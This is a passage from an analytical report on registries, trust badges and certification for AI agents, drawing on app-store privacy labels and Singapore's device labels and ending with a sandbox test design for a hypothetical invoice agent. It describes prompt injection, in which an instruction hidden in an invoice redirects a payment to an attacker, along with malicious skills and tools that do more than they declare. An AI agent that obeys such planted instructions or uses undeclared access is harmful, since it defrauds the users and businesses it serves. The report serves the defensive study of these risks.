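AgentRisk calculates a trust score for each agent from public data, such as GitHub repositories, profiles on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and blockchain events, according to *Introducing AgentRisk Trust Badges for AI Agents* (Agent-Risk, 2026). It does not test the agents. The score gives 60% weight to the average of the ratings for authenticity, consistency and transparency, and 40% to the average of the ratings for commitment and choice. If any of the first three ratings is below 2.0, the score cannot exceed 3.0.

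None of the five ratings covers an agent's permissions, so an agent with unlimited access to a bank account could score well if its profile is well kept. A developer claims a badge by placing a code in the agent's repository or profile description, which proves control of that page. AgentRisk signs each score, which proves that nobody has altered it. At its launch in May 2026, AgentRisk listed 964,488 agents on 28 platforms, but no outside developer had displayed its badge.

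Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates are closer to the tested tier, but they would cover only how independently an agent acts. The developer would give an outside body a copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent acts at a certain level of independence and no higher. That body would run private tests before issuing a certificate. One possible test starts the agent on a set of tasks without help and adds human involvement in stages until the agent succeeds often enough. Pellow's agent would be at level 4 of 5, where the user only approves important steps. Its certificate would show that the agent waits for approval, but not that it drafts the right payments. Feng and colleagues also warn that people at this level may approve actions without really looking, which could happen here after an employee has approved 60 correct payments.

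Chan and colleagues propose certificates with a wider range of claims, including an agent's tools, capabilities, authorised autonomy and treatment of sensitive data. Users, deployers or outside auditors could make the claims. A certifier would need a way to withdraw a certificate, because a claim about future behaviour may become outdated as the agent runs. Chan and colleagues leave open who should make which claim and when to revoke it.

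The largest two-tier scheme now running covers companies' AI services, not single versions of an agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a public registry where a company can publish its answers to a security questionnaire at Level 1 or undergo an independent assessment at Level 2. For an intermediate badge, Valid-AI-ted, software grades the questionnaire. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that self-assessments in the alliance's similar, older registry for cloud services varied in quality. Automated grading can find vague or missing answers, but a well-written false answer may still earn a good grade.

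### Why developers would take part

The most immediate reason for a developer to join is to win customers. A vendor can refer buyers to a public entry instead of answering the same questions for each one, and Chan and colleagues expect the strongest demand for certification in government and in regulated fields such as health. Large companies have already joined the Cloud Security Alliance's registry. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk, and reports that Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the launch. These companies already employ compliance staff, so their quick progress is weak evidence that a developer with three employees would join.

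Access to platforms could be a stronger incentive. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models what happens when a platform such as an online shop can block an agent that a user has authorised. In the model, developers invest too little in agents if the platform can shut them out at will, and too little in safety if users have an unconditional right to bring them in. The paper proposes letting platforms refuse uncertified agents but not certified ones merely for being automated. That would give Pellow a good reason to seek a test. The result comes from a theoretical model with illustrative simulations, and someone would still have to make platforms honour the certificate.

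Werbach would offer legal protection in return for registration. At the highest of his three levels, the owner would also have to post a bond, money set aside to pay for harm the agent causes. A bond could counter the adverse selection in the invented market, because owners of unsafe agents should expect to lose their bonds more often.

Developers also have reasons not to take part. Attackers can learn from Pellow's record that its agent reads invoices and drafts payments, which is useful to anyone sending false invoices. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry that agent identifiers could help attackers choose targets. The legal advantage of saying little or being vague also applies here.

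### Is the free tier worth having?

The number of agents is a large part of the case for the free tier. OpenSSF chose self-certification because paying someone to evaluate each of millions of open-source projects would not be feasible. AgentRisk's list of nearly a million agents suggests a similar problem, and agents also need a new test whenever they change substantially. If a registry accepted only tested agents, most agents on the market would probably have no entry. Filling in a form takes the developer perhaps an hour, and a small developer may discover in the process that its agent has a permission it doesn't need.

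A free entry is also a public commitment. Unlike "secure by design", the claim "cannot send email" can be disproved by a customer who finds an unexpected message in the "Sent" folder. The registry's log shows when the developer made the claim and whether the wording later changed. Customers, journalists and courts can use that evidence, which gives developers a reason to check their claims before publishing them.

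OpenSSF's experience supports this only in part. It considers the risk of false claims small because users can check the claims and OpenSSF can override them, sometimes automatically. For example, its software treats every project on GitHub as meeting a requirement for multi-factor login. Outsiders can inspect the evidence for open-source software, but they often can't for a closed agent on a private server, so a false claim about one may stand until an incident exposes it.

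The most serious objection to the free tier is that its badge looks like approval. The badge is on the developer's website, but the word "unverified" is in the registry, and a consumer who decides in under a minute may never click through. The wording of existing services could add to the confusion. AgentRisk hopes its badge will come to signal that an agent is "tracked and verified", although it scores agents without testing them. Agent Trust API, a service in public beta, labels agents that score above 80 out of 100 "Certified" and describes them as fully trusted. SwarmScore V2, a draft specification for a safety score, is more careful. It was posted with the IETF, an internet standards body that lets anyone submit drafts, and it forbids presenting its test results as a general safety certification. Even if publishers follow that rule, a hurried reader could still mistake the score for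 one.

A registry can keep most of the benefits and avoid much of this problem by offering free records without a free badge. Pellow could publish its access claims and link to them in plain text, but only an agent with a current test result would get a badge to display. Adverse selection would then matter less, because readers would use the free record to find out what the agent can do, such as draft payments of up to £2,000, rather than whether it is safe. That information is useful whether the developer is careful or careless, as long as it is true. The free tier therefore depends mainly on how accurately developers declare access, which researchers can measure by comparing the declarations with the agents' code.

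## Declared access in agent directories and skill marketplaces

Developers already publish machine-readable descriptions of their agents and of the tools and skills that extend them. Few of the formats they use have a field for access, and none of the directories that publish the descriptions is required to check them against the code. Researchers have compared descriptions with code for thousands of tools and skills, and their results are the best available evidence on how accurate a free registry of access claims might be.

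### What each description contains

An agent card is a file that describes an agent under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents from different companies use to find one another and hand over tasks. The agent's operator writes the card and publishes it at a fixed address on its own website. In the format Google Cloud documents, the card gives the agent's name, provider, version, web address and skills. A "security schemes" field lists the ways a caller can log in, but no field covers the data or tools the agent itself can reach. A skill on the card consists only of a name, tags and examples (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Pellow could list "prepare payments" as a skill of its invoice agent, but it could mention the mailbox only in the free-text description.

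The operator can sign the card. Signing software first puts the card's contents into a standard order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same text to sign. A reader's software repeats this step before checking the signature. Signing protects against an attack Ghumare describes, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the tasks. However, the attacker could sign the altered card with another key, so the reader also has to know whose key to expect. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for one agent-building toolkit, signing a card and checking the signature are both optional. A2A has no standard registry. Google runs its own, which validates each uploaded card against the A2A specification, according to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*. This validation checks the card's format but does not test the agent's behaviour.

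The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which agents call outside tools, such as a PDF converter or a database search. A program that offers such tools is an MCP server, and its publisher can list it in the MCP Registry. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) explains that publishers must log in through GitHub. To publish under a company's domain name, they must also add a code to the domain's public settings. The registry holds information about the server but not its code, and it leaves code security to the sites that host the software. A listing under a bank's domain name therefore comes from someone who controls that domain, but its tools may still do more than described. The server supplies the tool descriptions that agents use to decide which tool to call.

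A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task such as filling in PDF forms. Its manifest is a block of fields at the top of the main file. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description. The optional `compatibility` field is free text where an author can mention that the skill needs internet access. Another optional field, `allowed-tools`, lists tools the skill may use without further approval.

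In at least one major agent, the `allowed-tools` field lists the tools that the agent can run without asking the user. Every other tool remains available, although the field's name suggests a limit. An author who adds a tool to the list therefore reduces the user's control. The specification calls the field experimental and warns that support for it may vary, and the software developer Willison (2025) described the whole document as heavily under-specified. The official validator checks that the fields are correctly formatted and follow the naming rules.

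Two newer designs add statements from other parties. AgentFacts uses signed credentials for claims about an agent, so a reader can check who issued each one. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has separate registries for agents' identities, customers' scores and the results of outside checks. The agent's owner requests each check and authorises each customer who leaves a score, so the owner has some control over what appears. According to the proposal, fake customers can still inflate a score, and registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

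| Record | Who writes it | Where it can state access | What a signature or login proves | Check before listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The agent's operator | Free-text description | Nobody has changed the card since the key's holder signed it | None required; Google's registry checks the format |
| MCP Registry entry | The server's publisher | Free-text tool descriptions, supplied by the server | The publisher controls a GitHub account and, for some names, a domain | Account and domain |
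| Skill manifest | The skill's author | List of pre-approved tools; free text | Nothing, as the format has no signature | Depends on the marketplace |
| AgentFacts | Whoever issues each claim | Signed claims about capabilities | Who issued the claim, and that it is unaltered | Depends on the issuer |
| ERC-8004 | The agent's owner; customers and validators add scores | Free-text description | The file belongs to the registered agent | None; outside checks are optional |

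### How often descriptions match the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. The study's software gathered the code each tool runs, following calls to other functions up to three steps deep, and asked a language model whether the description matched.

The model's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. On 400 tools that Shi and colleagues also judged by hand, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether a tool's description and code were consistent. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found every mismatch, but 21% of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. The researchers therefore asked both questions and had the model settle any disagreement between the answers. A registry that used a language model to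 screen entries would need a similar precaution.

Of the 17,030 tools that had descriptions, 1,907 (11%) did not match them, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description. In the hand check, 8 of 200 flagged tools did match their descriptions, and 5 of 200 unflagged tools did not. Since most tools were unflagged, the software probably missed more mismatches than it wrongly reported. Applying both error rates to all the described tools raises the estimate from 11% to about 13%, although five misses are too few for a precise correction.

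Most of these mismatches do not concern access. The most common, at 35%, is a description that promises a feature the code lacks. About a quarter are undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data to an outside service. These affect roughly 470 tools, or just under 3% of those with a description. The true rate of undeclared access is probably higher, because some tools in the other categories also access more than their descriptions suggest.

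*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in Bai and colleagues' experiment. A language model read every file in each skill and listed the kinds of access it found evidence of. It found that half of the skills could run shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer's operating system. It also found network access in 31% and access to credentials in 13%.

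Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable manifest, about 13%, listed any pre-approved tools. Of those 770 lists, 59% left out at least one kind of access that the skill had, and 39% included at least one that it did not appear to use. Some lists did both, and 22% matched the code. The omissions were mostly shell commands and network connections, while skill authors tended to list file reading unnecessarily.

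The field is meant to pre-approve tools, not to list everything a skill can do, so the 59% figure is not a rate of false claims. If a skill's author pre-approves reading files but leaves shell commands off the list, the agent has to ask the user before running one. Pandey and colleagues count that list as understated, although it is the more cautious choice. The 39% figure is more worrying for users, because those lists remove confirmation prompts for tools the skill does not need.

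The scanner behind these figures also belongs to Metano Labs, a company that employs three of the five researchers. No outside party has evaluated the scanner, and the researchers report no false-positive rate. On ClawHub, 88% of lists were understated, compared with 31% on skillsmp, but a few prolific publishers may account for part of the difference. One publisher contributed 266 of the skills.

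The findings on skills are good evidence that developers will leave an optional access field blank. They are weaker evidence about a form on which the registry explicitly asks developers to list all access and penalises false answers, because neither study examined such a form. The MCP results may be a better guide to how accurate declarations would be, because a tool's description is supposed to explain what the tool does. Based on those results, a registry with 1,000 tools could expect more than 100 misleading entries.

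### Carelessness and deceit

Many of the mismatches Shi and colleagues found between descriptions and code look like carelessness, though a mismatch alone does not show why it arose. MCP's Python toolkit can turn a programmer's comment in the code into the tool's public description, so an outdated comment can unintentionally become a false claim. Just 8% of the servers account for 60% of the errors, and tools on the same server tend to have the same kind of error, as one would expect if a developer reused a template. One tool that offers weather forecasts actually looks up exchange rates, which seems unlikely to be deliberate deception.

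Other cases are harder to judge. A tool described as repeating a message also adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. The code would look the same whether it was left over from debugging or written to steal the key. A registry can correct or delist the entry without deciding which it was, but it needs evidence of intent before it calls the developer dishonest.

Pandey and colleagues report that the security company Snyk has documented live campaigns of malicious skills on ClawHub. Estimates of how common such skills are depend on the standard of proof. Their paper cites a study of 31,132 skills in which an automated reading of the files found likely malicious intent in about 5%. It also cites a project that collected 98,380 skills and ran 4,287 suspicious ones in isolation with fake credentials. The project confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. That is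 a minimum, because the researchers did not run the rest.

Pandey and colleagues' scanner flagged 5.4% of skills as suspicious or malicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offered hacking tools, which have legitimate uses in security testing. The researchers had not finished reviewing the flagged skills by hand when they published, so they had not reported them to either marketplace.

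Broad access is not a reliable sign of malice. Of the 1,621 skills whose access posed the most serious risks, about 80% showed no sign of hostile intent. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen unflagged skills in full and found no threat that the scanner had missed. A registry that treated broad access as a sign of dishonesty would mostly accuse honest developers, and a malicious developer could still file an accurate declaration.

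The documentation for skillsmp describes an automated security scan at installation, while ClawHub's describes no required review before publication. Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 6.6% of skills on skillsmp and 3.6% on ClawHub. They sampled the two marketplaces differently and did not test either one's controls, so the figures cannot be used to judge whether scanning helps.

### Making the platform enforce the claim

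Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor, rather than the developer, could work out a skill's access from its files and sign the result for that version. They have not built such a system. It would suit skills, which come with their files, but not Pellow's agent, whose code stays on private servers. The results would also go out of date, because a skill's behaviour can change without any edit by its author. Of the 2,871 skills that depend on other software, 99% leave the version of at least one component open.

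The other remedy is for the platform to grant an agent only the access its developer declared. The behaviour certificates in *A2AS* work this way. They can restrict an agent to reading certain files, stop it from writing any, or allow only approved commands.

When a platform enforces declared access, an agent stops working if its developer declares too little, so the developer notices the mistake and has a reason to fix it. Declaring too much causes no immediate failure. In earlier studies of phone apps, browser extensions and voice assistants, where platforms enforced permissions, researchers found that developers usually asked for more than they needed. An enforced declaration is therefore a reliable upper limit on an agent's access, but developers may set that limit too high.

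A platform also needs suitable terms for the permissions it enforces. The skill manifest, for example, has no field for access to credentials. This problem seems solvable, since the permission set in *SkillGuard* (2026) covered 99.93% of the protected objects the researchers identified in 1,260 skills. Shell commands are harder, because a skill that can run any command can reach most of what the computer can. A2AS places its controls on tools and files inside the agent's own code, so a program started from the shell may bypass them. The operating system's file and network restrictions would still apply to that program.

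A fixed limit can also be too broad for a particular task. A skill that summarises reports and emails them needs permission to send email, but not when the user wants only a summary. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore tries to restrict skills more finely than a single list would. But choosing permissions for each task is error-prone. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't.

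Four of Shi and colleagues' cases show what enforced limits can and cannot stop.

| What the tool offers | What its code does | Would an enforced limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a local PDF to text | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | Yes, blocking network access stops the upload |
| Repeat a message | Adds a secret key to the reply | Yes, if the platform withholds the key from the tool |
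| Run "safe" queries on a salary database | Runs any database command | Partly; a read-only account stops changes, but the tool can still read every salary |
| Submit a trading order after the user approves | Submits it without asking | Only if the platform asks for approval itself |

Limits work best on files, network connections and the permissions that services such as mail providers grant, because software outside the agent can check each request against a simple rule. They do not stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. A2AS gives the example of an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The A2AS certificate would restrict the agent to reading, so it couldn't schedule a payment. But Pellow's customers bought their agent to draft payments, and a draft payment of £1,900 to the wrong account would be within both the agent's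 permissions and its £2,000 limit.

For this attack, A2AS also suggests a rule that a person must confirm sensitive details such as bank accounts. But it puts the rule in text the model reads, and acknowledges that some models may only partly follow such rules. It also warns that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security, and reports no tests of how well the certificates work. Pellow's agent cannot skip the approval in the bank's app, but the employee would still have to notice that the account number had changed.

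## Two earlier tiered schemes: app-store labels and Singapore's device labels

The studies of tools and skills compared code with descriptions that did not have to be complete. Apple and Google require developers to fill in a form declaring what data their apps collect, and Google can remove an app whose answers are wrong. Google also arranges outside reviews of some apps. In Singapore, makers of internet-connected devices can earn a label at one of four levels. The lowest requires a declaration from the maker, and the highest requires a laboratory to try to break into the device. These schemes have run for years, so they give some idea of how accurate required declarations are and how many developers go on to have their products tested.

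### What the app stores ask for

Apple launched its privacy labels in December 2020. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the form that developers fill in. The developer picks the data the app collects from a list of 32 items, such as email address or precise location, and says why the app collects each one, for example for analytics or third-party advertising. The developer also states whether the data is used to track the user or linked to the user's identity. Apple says it has not verified the answers.

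On this form, data counts as "collected" only if it leaves the phone and the developer or a partner can access it for an extended period. An app that reads the whole address book but keeps it on the phone can therefore leave contacts off its label. An access claim for an agent has to be broader, because an agent can do harm with data it never sends to its developer, for example by deleting it.

Google Play launched a similar Data safety section in 2022. It has 38 data types and separates data that an app collects from data it shares with third parties, according to *Disclosure Divergence* (2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Google lets developers define collection and sharing very narrowly and exempts supposedly anonymised data.

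*KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store secret keys, notes that Google requires every developer to complete the form, even for an app that collects nothing. If Google finds a discrepancy, it can block the app's updates or remove the app. Yet *KeyDroid* cites a May 2023 count in which only 46.8% of apps reported any data. About a year later, it found that more apps had labels, but still far fewer than Google requires.

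### How often the labels are wrong

The most direct check is to run an app and watch what it sends. Xiao and colleagues collected 366,685 iPhone apps. Running them all would have taken too long, so they drew a sample of 6,332 by looking for apps that call functions returning sensitive data and for apps whose labels contradicted their own privacy policies. Their software operated each app automatically, recorded the data the app sent over the internet and estimated the purpose.

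Xiao and colleagues fully tested 5,102 apps and found that 3,423 (67%) had labels that did not match their behaviour. They counted three types of mismatch. Suppose an app sends out the phone's device ID for both analytics and advertising. Its label could omit the device ID (3,281 apps had this type of mismatch), list it only for some other purpose (1,628 apps), or list it for analytics but not advertising (677 apps). Some apps had more than one type. Declaring an extra purpose did not count as a mismatch.

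The 67% does not apply to the App Store as a whole, because the researchers chose apps likely to be informative. The 3,423 apps are about 1% of those they collected, but the true share could be higher because they did not run most of the rest. They also could not check whether a company links data to a user's identity, because that usually happens on the company's servers. Anyone checking Pellow's invoice agent would have the same difficulty with most of its record.

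Many developers may not know that their labels are wrong. Apple holds them responsible for the whole app, including advertising and analytics software from other companies, but developers often don't know what that software collects. Xiao and colleagues read 18 of these suppliers' instructions for filling in the label and found 14 sets incorrect, incomplete or vague. For example, Flurry's analytics software collected precise location from 76 apps, but Flurry's instructions did not tell developers to declare location, so a developer who followed them would have published a false label. Agent developers are in a similar position when they rely on a model host or an outside tool.

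The best-known check of Google Play's labels is *See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation that compared apps' labels with their privacy policies. It covered the 20 most popular paid apps and the 20 most popular free ones, and gave only six an "OK" grade (MediaPost, *Mozilla Finds Contradictions Between Google Play Store Data Safety Labels, Privacy Policies*). Mozilla said the labels were false or misleading for nearly 80% of the apps.

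Stopper and Caltrider did not observe what the apps did, so a mismatch between a label and a privacy policy could mean that the policy was wrong and the label right. *Mozilla* (2023), a news article about the study, quotes a related objection from Google that a company's privacy policy may cover many products, while a label covers one app.

Later evidence gives that objection some support. *PrivPRISM* (2026) examined the permissions requested and the functions called in the code of about 5,000 Android games. The data types on the labels generally had some support in the code. But the privacy policies named many data types that appeared in neither the label nor the code, apparently because developers write policies broadly to obtain blanket consent and limit their liability. Mozilla's figure is therefore probably too high as an error rate for labels.

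*PrivPRISM*'s result is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding, because a label can be right about every item it lists and still omit others. *Helping Code Reviewer Prioritize* (2023) found such omissions in popular Android apps by reconstructing their source code. The chat app Kik sent location data off the phone and the travel app Omio sent national ID data, but neither declared this on Google Play.

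Labels can also mislead by declaring too much. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 labels by hand and classed 11% as over-reporting. Instagram's label, for instance, declared every data type on the form. Such a label protects the developer from accusations of concealment, but a buyer can't use it to compare apps. The study classed another 13% as under-reporting because they declared one data type or none. That test is too crude, since it flagged the label of Signal, a messaging app designed to collect very little.

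*Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) compared Google Play labels with what developers said their apps did. The two differed on data sharing in 42% of cases. Some developers had misunderstood the form. One wrote that the app collected no personal data, "only" anonymous analytics through Google's Firebase service. Another had left a box unticked, so the form was unfinished. These developers volunteered their mistakes, so they were probably not trying to deceive anyone. A registry could reduce some of these errors with clearer questions and automatic checks for contradictory answers. Such checks could flag the many Google Play labels on which developers state that the app neither collects nor shares data but also that it encrypts the data it sends.

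Together, the studies suggest that requiring a form does not ensure that it is accurate. The possibility of removal gives developers a reason to be careful only if they expect someone to check.

### Google's outside reviews

Google also lets a developer pay for an outside check. An approved laboratory tests the app against a published standard for mobile security, including how the app stores and encrypts data. If the app passes, the developer can show an "Independent security review" badge in the Data safety section. Google warns developers that the review may not cover the accuracy of their declarations. Because the badge appears beside those declarations, a user could easily conclude that the laboratory had confirmed them.

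Google requires some apps that access its users' accounts to undergo an outside security assessment. It classes some permissions, including the one to read Gmail messages, as restricted. A publicly available app that handles restricted data on its own servers generally needs an assessment every year. The level of assessment depends on the data the app can reach and how many people use it. At lower levels, an assessor reviews evidence from the developer's own tests, and at higher levels the assessor does the testing.

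Pellow's agent would probably need this assessment if customers connected it to Gmail. Tying the test to the access requested has two advantages over a purely voluntary test. Developers of the riskiest products can't opt out, and a developer can avoid the cost by asking for less access. But the assessment concerns the security of Pellow's systems, so the agent could pass and still obey an instruction a fraudster had hidden in an invoice.

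### Singapore's four levels

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. The scheme first covered Wi-Fi routers and smart-home hubs, and soon expanded to all consumer devices, such as cameras and door locks. The label shows one to four asterisks. The current rules in the table come from the agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025), and the application fees come from its *CLS(IoT) Updates*.

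| Level | What the manufacturer must meet | What the laboratory does | Fee (Singapore dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default password; a way to handle reports of flaws; software updates | Reviews the declaration and supporting evidence | 57 |
| 2 | All mandatory provisions of a European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645 | Reviews the declaration and supporting evidence | 142 |
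| 3 | Level 2, plus eight provisions on secure development | Also scans the firmware (the device's built-in software) and any companion phone app | 633 |
| 4 | The same as Level 3 | Also checks the declared measures on the device itself and tries to break in | 2,347 |

Levels 1 and 2 are based on the manufacturer's declaration, and nobody tests the device. But the manufacturer has to support each claim with evidence such as screenshots or process charts. Since April 2025, manufacturers have also needed an approved laboratory to review this evidence and give a reasoned verdict on each requirement before they can apply. The agency then reviews both the evidence and the verdict. Singapore's lowest level is therefore stricter than both Apple's label and an agent registry that publishes whatever the developer enters.

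At Level 3, the manufacturer gives the laboratory the firmware, a list of its software components and the permissions its phone app requests. The laboratory spends three to five working days scanning these files for malware, common programming errors, passwords or keys written into the code, and components with known vulnerabilities. It also looks for permissions that the phone app doesn't seem to need, such as access to the user's calendar. This permissions check is close to the least-privilege check that the practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted for agents.

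Level 4 is the only level at which the laboratory must confirm that the device has the security measures the manufacturer declared. The laboratory also carries out a minimum set of prescribed attacks and spends at least four days on attacks of its own design. The whole evaluation should take no more than 15 working days. A device passes if the laboratory finds no critical or significant vulnerability. The agency claims only that such a device should resist a basic attacker. It also keeps one unit of the device so that it can investigate if someone later reports a flaw.

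The agency's application fees are low, and in April 2025 it cut them by more than a third for every level except the first. But the manufacturer also hires the laboratory itself, so the total cost is presumably much higher, especially at Level 4.

A label is valid for as long as the manufacturer promises security updates, up to three years, according to the agency's FAQ page, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme*. If a product does not meet the declared requirements, the agency asks the manufacturer to fix it, or reviews or removes the label. Laboratories must report any false declarations they find, so the agency does not rely only on complaints from the public.

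### How many products have a label, and at which level

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). The agency's list of current products had 516 entries in early March, so about 40% of the labels ever awarded were no longer on it. Most of these had probably expired, but the totals do not show how many labels the agency withdrew. By June the current list had 511 entries.

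The agency's *CLS Full Product List*, which has since reached 897 entries, also keeps archived products. An agent registry should do the same, because a buyer may want to know what a developer claimed about a product that is no longer on sale. However, one router on the list has an expiry date a day before its issue date and is still listed as active, a mistake that a simple automatic check would catch.

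*Ask the Experts* (2020), a study of what a security label for devices should contain, warned that manufacturers might aim only for the lowest certification level. Singapore's early figures are consistent with that. Two years after the launch, one level, presumably Level 1, accounted for 84% of applications, according to *Transforming Mindsets, Harmonising Standards* (Lim, 2022), a presentation by a director at the agency. Lim also reported that developers were starting to apply for higher levels after obtaining Level 1.

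The newest entries are less concentrated at Level 1. Of the ten latest on the full list, two are at Level 1, six at Level 2 and two at Level 4, though five of the six at Level 2 are ASUS routers. On the June 2026 list, seven of the ten latest were at Level 1, so samples this small vary a good deal. But in both samples, eight of the ten products were at Level 1 or 2, where nobody tests the device. Nine of the ten in each were routers or other home-network equipment, so neither sample is a good guide to cameras or door locks.

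Routers are so common on the list partly because they are the only products that must meet the scheme's requirements. Every home router sold in Singapore has to meet Level 1. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information now considers Level 1 insufficient against attacks on weak encryption, authentication and storage, and expects to require Level 2 by the end of 2027. In 2025, Singapore took part in an international operation that found more than 2,700 infected devices in the country, including routers. The ministry says it is also reviewing whether to require assessment for other devices, such as internet-connected cameras.

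Even the lowest level seems to have improved some products. Lim reported that first-time applicants took 60 days on average to obtain Level 1, while experienced applicants took a few days, because newcomers needed time to make engineering changes and set up a support policy. The agency is describing its own scheme, but the explanation is plausible, because a manufacturer that has to document how its device avoids a universal default password will notice if the device has one.

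### Recognition abroad

Singapore accepts some foreign labels, and other countries accept its own, so that manufacturers can avoid repeating the same assessment in each country where they sell. According to the agency's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, Germany's label counts as Level 2, and South Korea's counts as Level 3 if it is graded "Basic" or higher. Products that comply with the UK's security law for connected devices can obtain Level 1 through a simplified application.

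The equivalences largely depend on the evidence behind each label. South Korea requires laboratory testing at every grade, so its middle grade corresponds to the first Singaporean level that includes such testing. An agent registry could likewise accept an outside certificate as a test result only if somebody had tested the agent.

Even basic requirements differ between countries. Japan and Singapore began recognising each other's labels in June 2026, but a manufacturer with a Singaporean label has to supply extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements that Singapore's Level 1 covers only partly or not at all. Recognition also depends on the other country keeping its scheme open. Singapore's arrangement with Finland, its first partner, ended in August 2025 because Finland had decided to close its scheme.

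A manufacturer that obtains a Singaporean label based on a foreign one cannot use the Singaporean label to apply for a third country's, according to the agency's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*. Without this rule, a product could collect labels in several countries based on a single assessment.

### Do buyers notice and understand the labels?

In a 2019 survey by Traficom, the Finnish agency that ran the country's label, two in three people said it was very important to have easily understandable information about the security of devices. The survey took place before the label launched, so it couldn't show whether people would use it. Finland later closed the scheme, but Singapore's account of the closure gives no reason, so the closure isn't evidence that buyers ignored the label.

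The evidence for Singapore is weaker still. In News Hub Asia's *How has the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) been received in Singapore?*, an interviewee suggests that consumers who don't know about the label may choose well-known brands instead. That is an opinion, but it is consistent with the earlier argument that a badge is most useful to developers without a reputation. They gain little from it if buyers have never heard of it.

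Buyers who do notice a label may read too much into it. *Security Update Labels* (2019) argues that consumers may assume a certificate covers a whole product when it covers only some components. *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis* (2020) describes similar criticism of an Australian proposal to print a security logo on packaging. Critics said the logo could not reflect weaknesses discovered later, and that users might think the device was permanently secure and stop installing updates.

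The Singapore agency's guide for buyers, *CLS(IoT) for Consumers*, says that a Level 2 product "has met all mandatory security requirements of international standards". It doesn't mention that, under the scheme's rules, Level 2 is based solely on the manufacturer's declaration. A buyer could infer this from the mention of third-party laboratories at Levels 3 and 4, but few people will read that closely. The asterisks make this worse because two look like half the assurance of four, when they mean that nobody has tested the device. For agents, the words "declared" and "tested" would be clearer than a number of asterisks.

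### What carries over to agents

The document review at Singapore's lower levels would be fairly easy to copy. Pellow could attach a screenshot of the permissions its agent requests from a mail provider, and a reviewer could check the claim "cannot send email" against it in a few minutes. The reviewer would catch careless errors but not forged evidence, and the entry would still need a note that nobody had tested the agent.

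Singapore's rule for routers and Google's for Gmail also suggest a way to deal with adverse selection. A platform could let any developer declare read access to a calendar, for example, but require a test before an agent can move money. Developers of unsafe agents with powerful permissions could then not avoid the test by staying in the free tier.

Singapore's approach to updates would work badly for AI agents. The scheme's public record for one camera, *Ezviz CS-TY1*, gives the model number, level and dates but no firmware version. At Levels 3 and 4, the laboratory tests particular files, but manufacturers must also keep updating their software, so a customer's device may soon run a version that no laboratory has tested. This is tolerable for a camera, because most updates fix flaws without changing what it does, but not for an agent, whose behaviour can change with a single edit to its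 instructions.

A device's firmware also stays the same between updates. If a laboratory finds that a camera requires a password, the camera will still require one tomorrow, regardless of what it films. But an agent's behaviour varies with what it reads. The same version of Pellow's agent might ignore an instruction planted in one invoice and follow a reworded version in the next. A Level 3 scan of the agent's files could find a password left in the code, but not this weakness.

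Level 4's improvised attacks are a better model for testing agents, but the level's pass rule would need to change. A router passes if the laboratory finds no serious way in. Under that rule, every combination of model and harness in the table from Bai and colleagues would fail, since some attacks succeeded against each one. A certifier of agents would have to decide how many successful attacks it will accept, out of how many attempts, and for which permissions.

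## What a sandbox test can and cannot show

A pass rule for agents, such as "at most two successful attacks in 200 attempts", depends on what the tester counts as an attack, an attempt and a success. These choices can make a published figure several times higher or lower. A test of Pellow's invented invoice agent shows where the tester makes each choice.

### Testing the invoice agent

The tester first fixes the version to be tested. Pellow submits Invoice Agent 2.3 with its code, instructions and settings, and names the dated release of Model M. The tester records a hash of the files and a list of the agent's permissions. Customers use a copy on Pellow's servers, but the tester should run the submitted copy itself, because Pellow could otherwise switch on extra safeguards for the week of the test.

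Next, the tester builds a small fictional company. It has a mailbox with a year of invoices, some private messages outside the "Invoices" folder, a list of 40 suppliers, and a bank that logs every draft payment. The private messages contain unique made-up strings, so if one turns up in outgoing traffic, the tester knows data has leaked. After each run, the tester restores the mailbox, the bank and the agent's memory to their starting state, because an instruction the agent stored in one run could otherwise affect the next.

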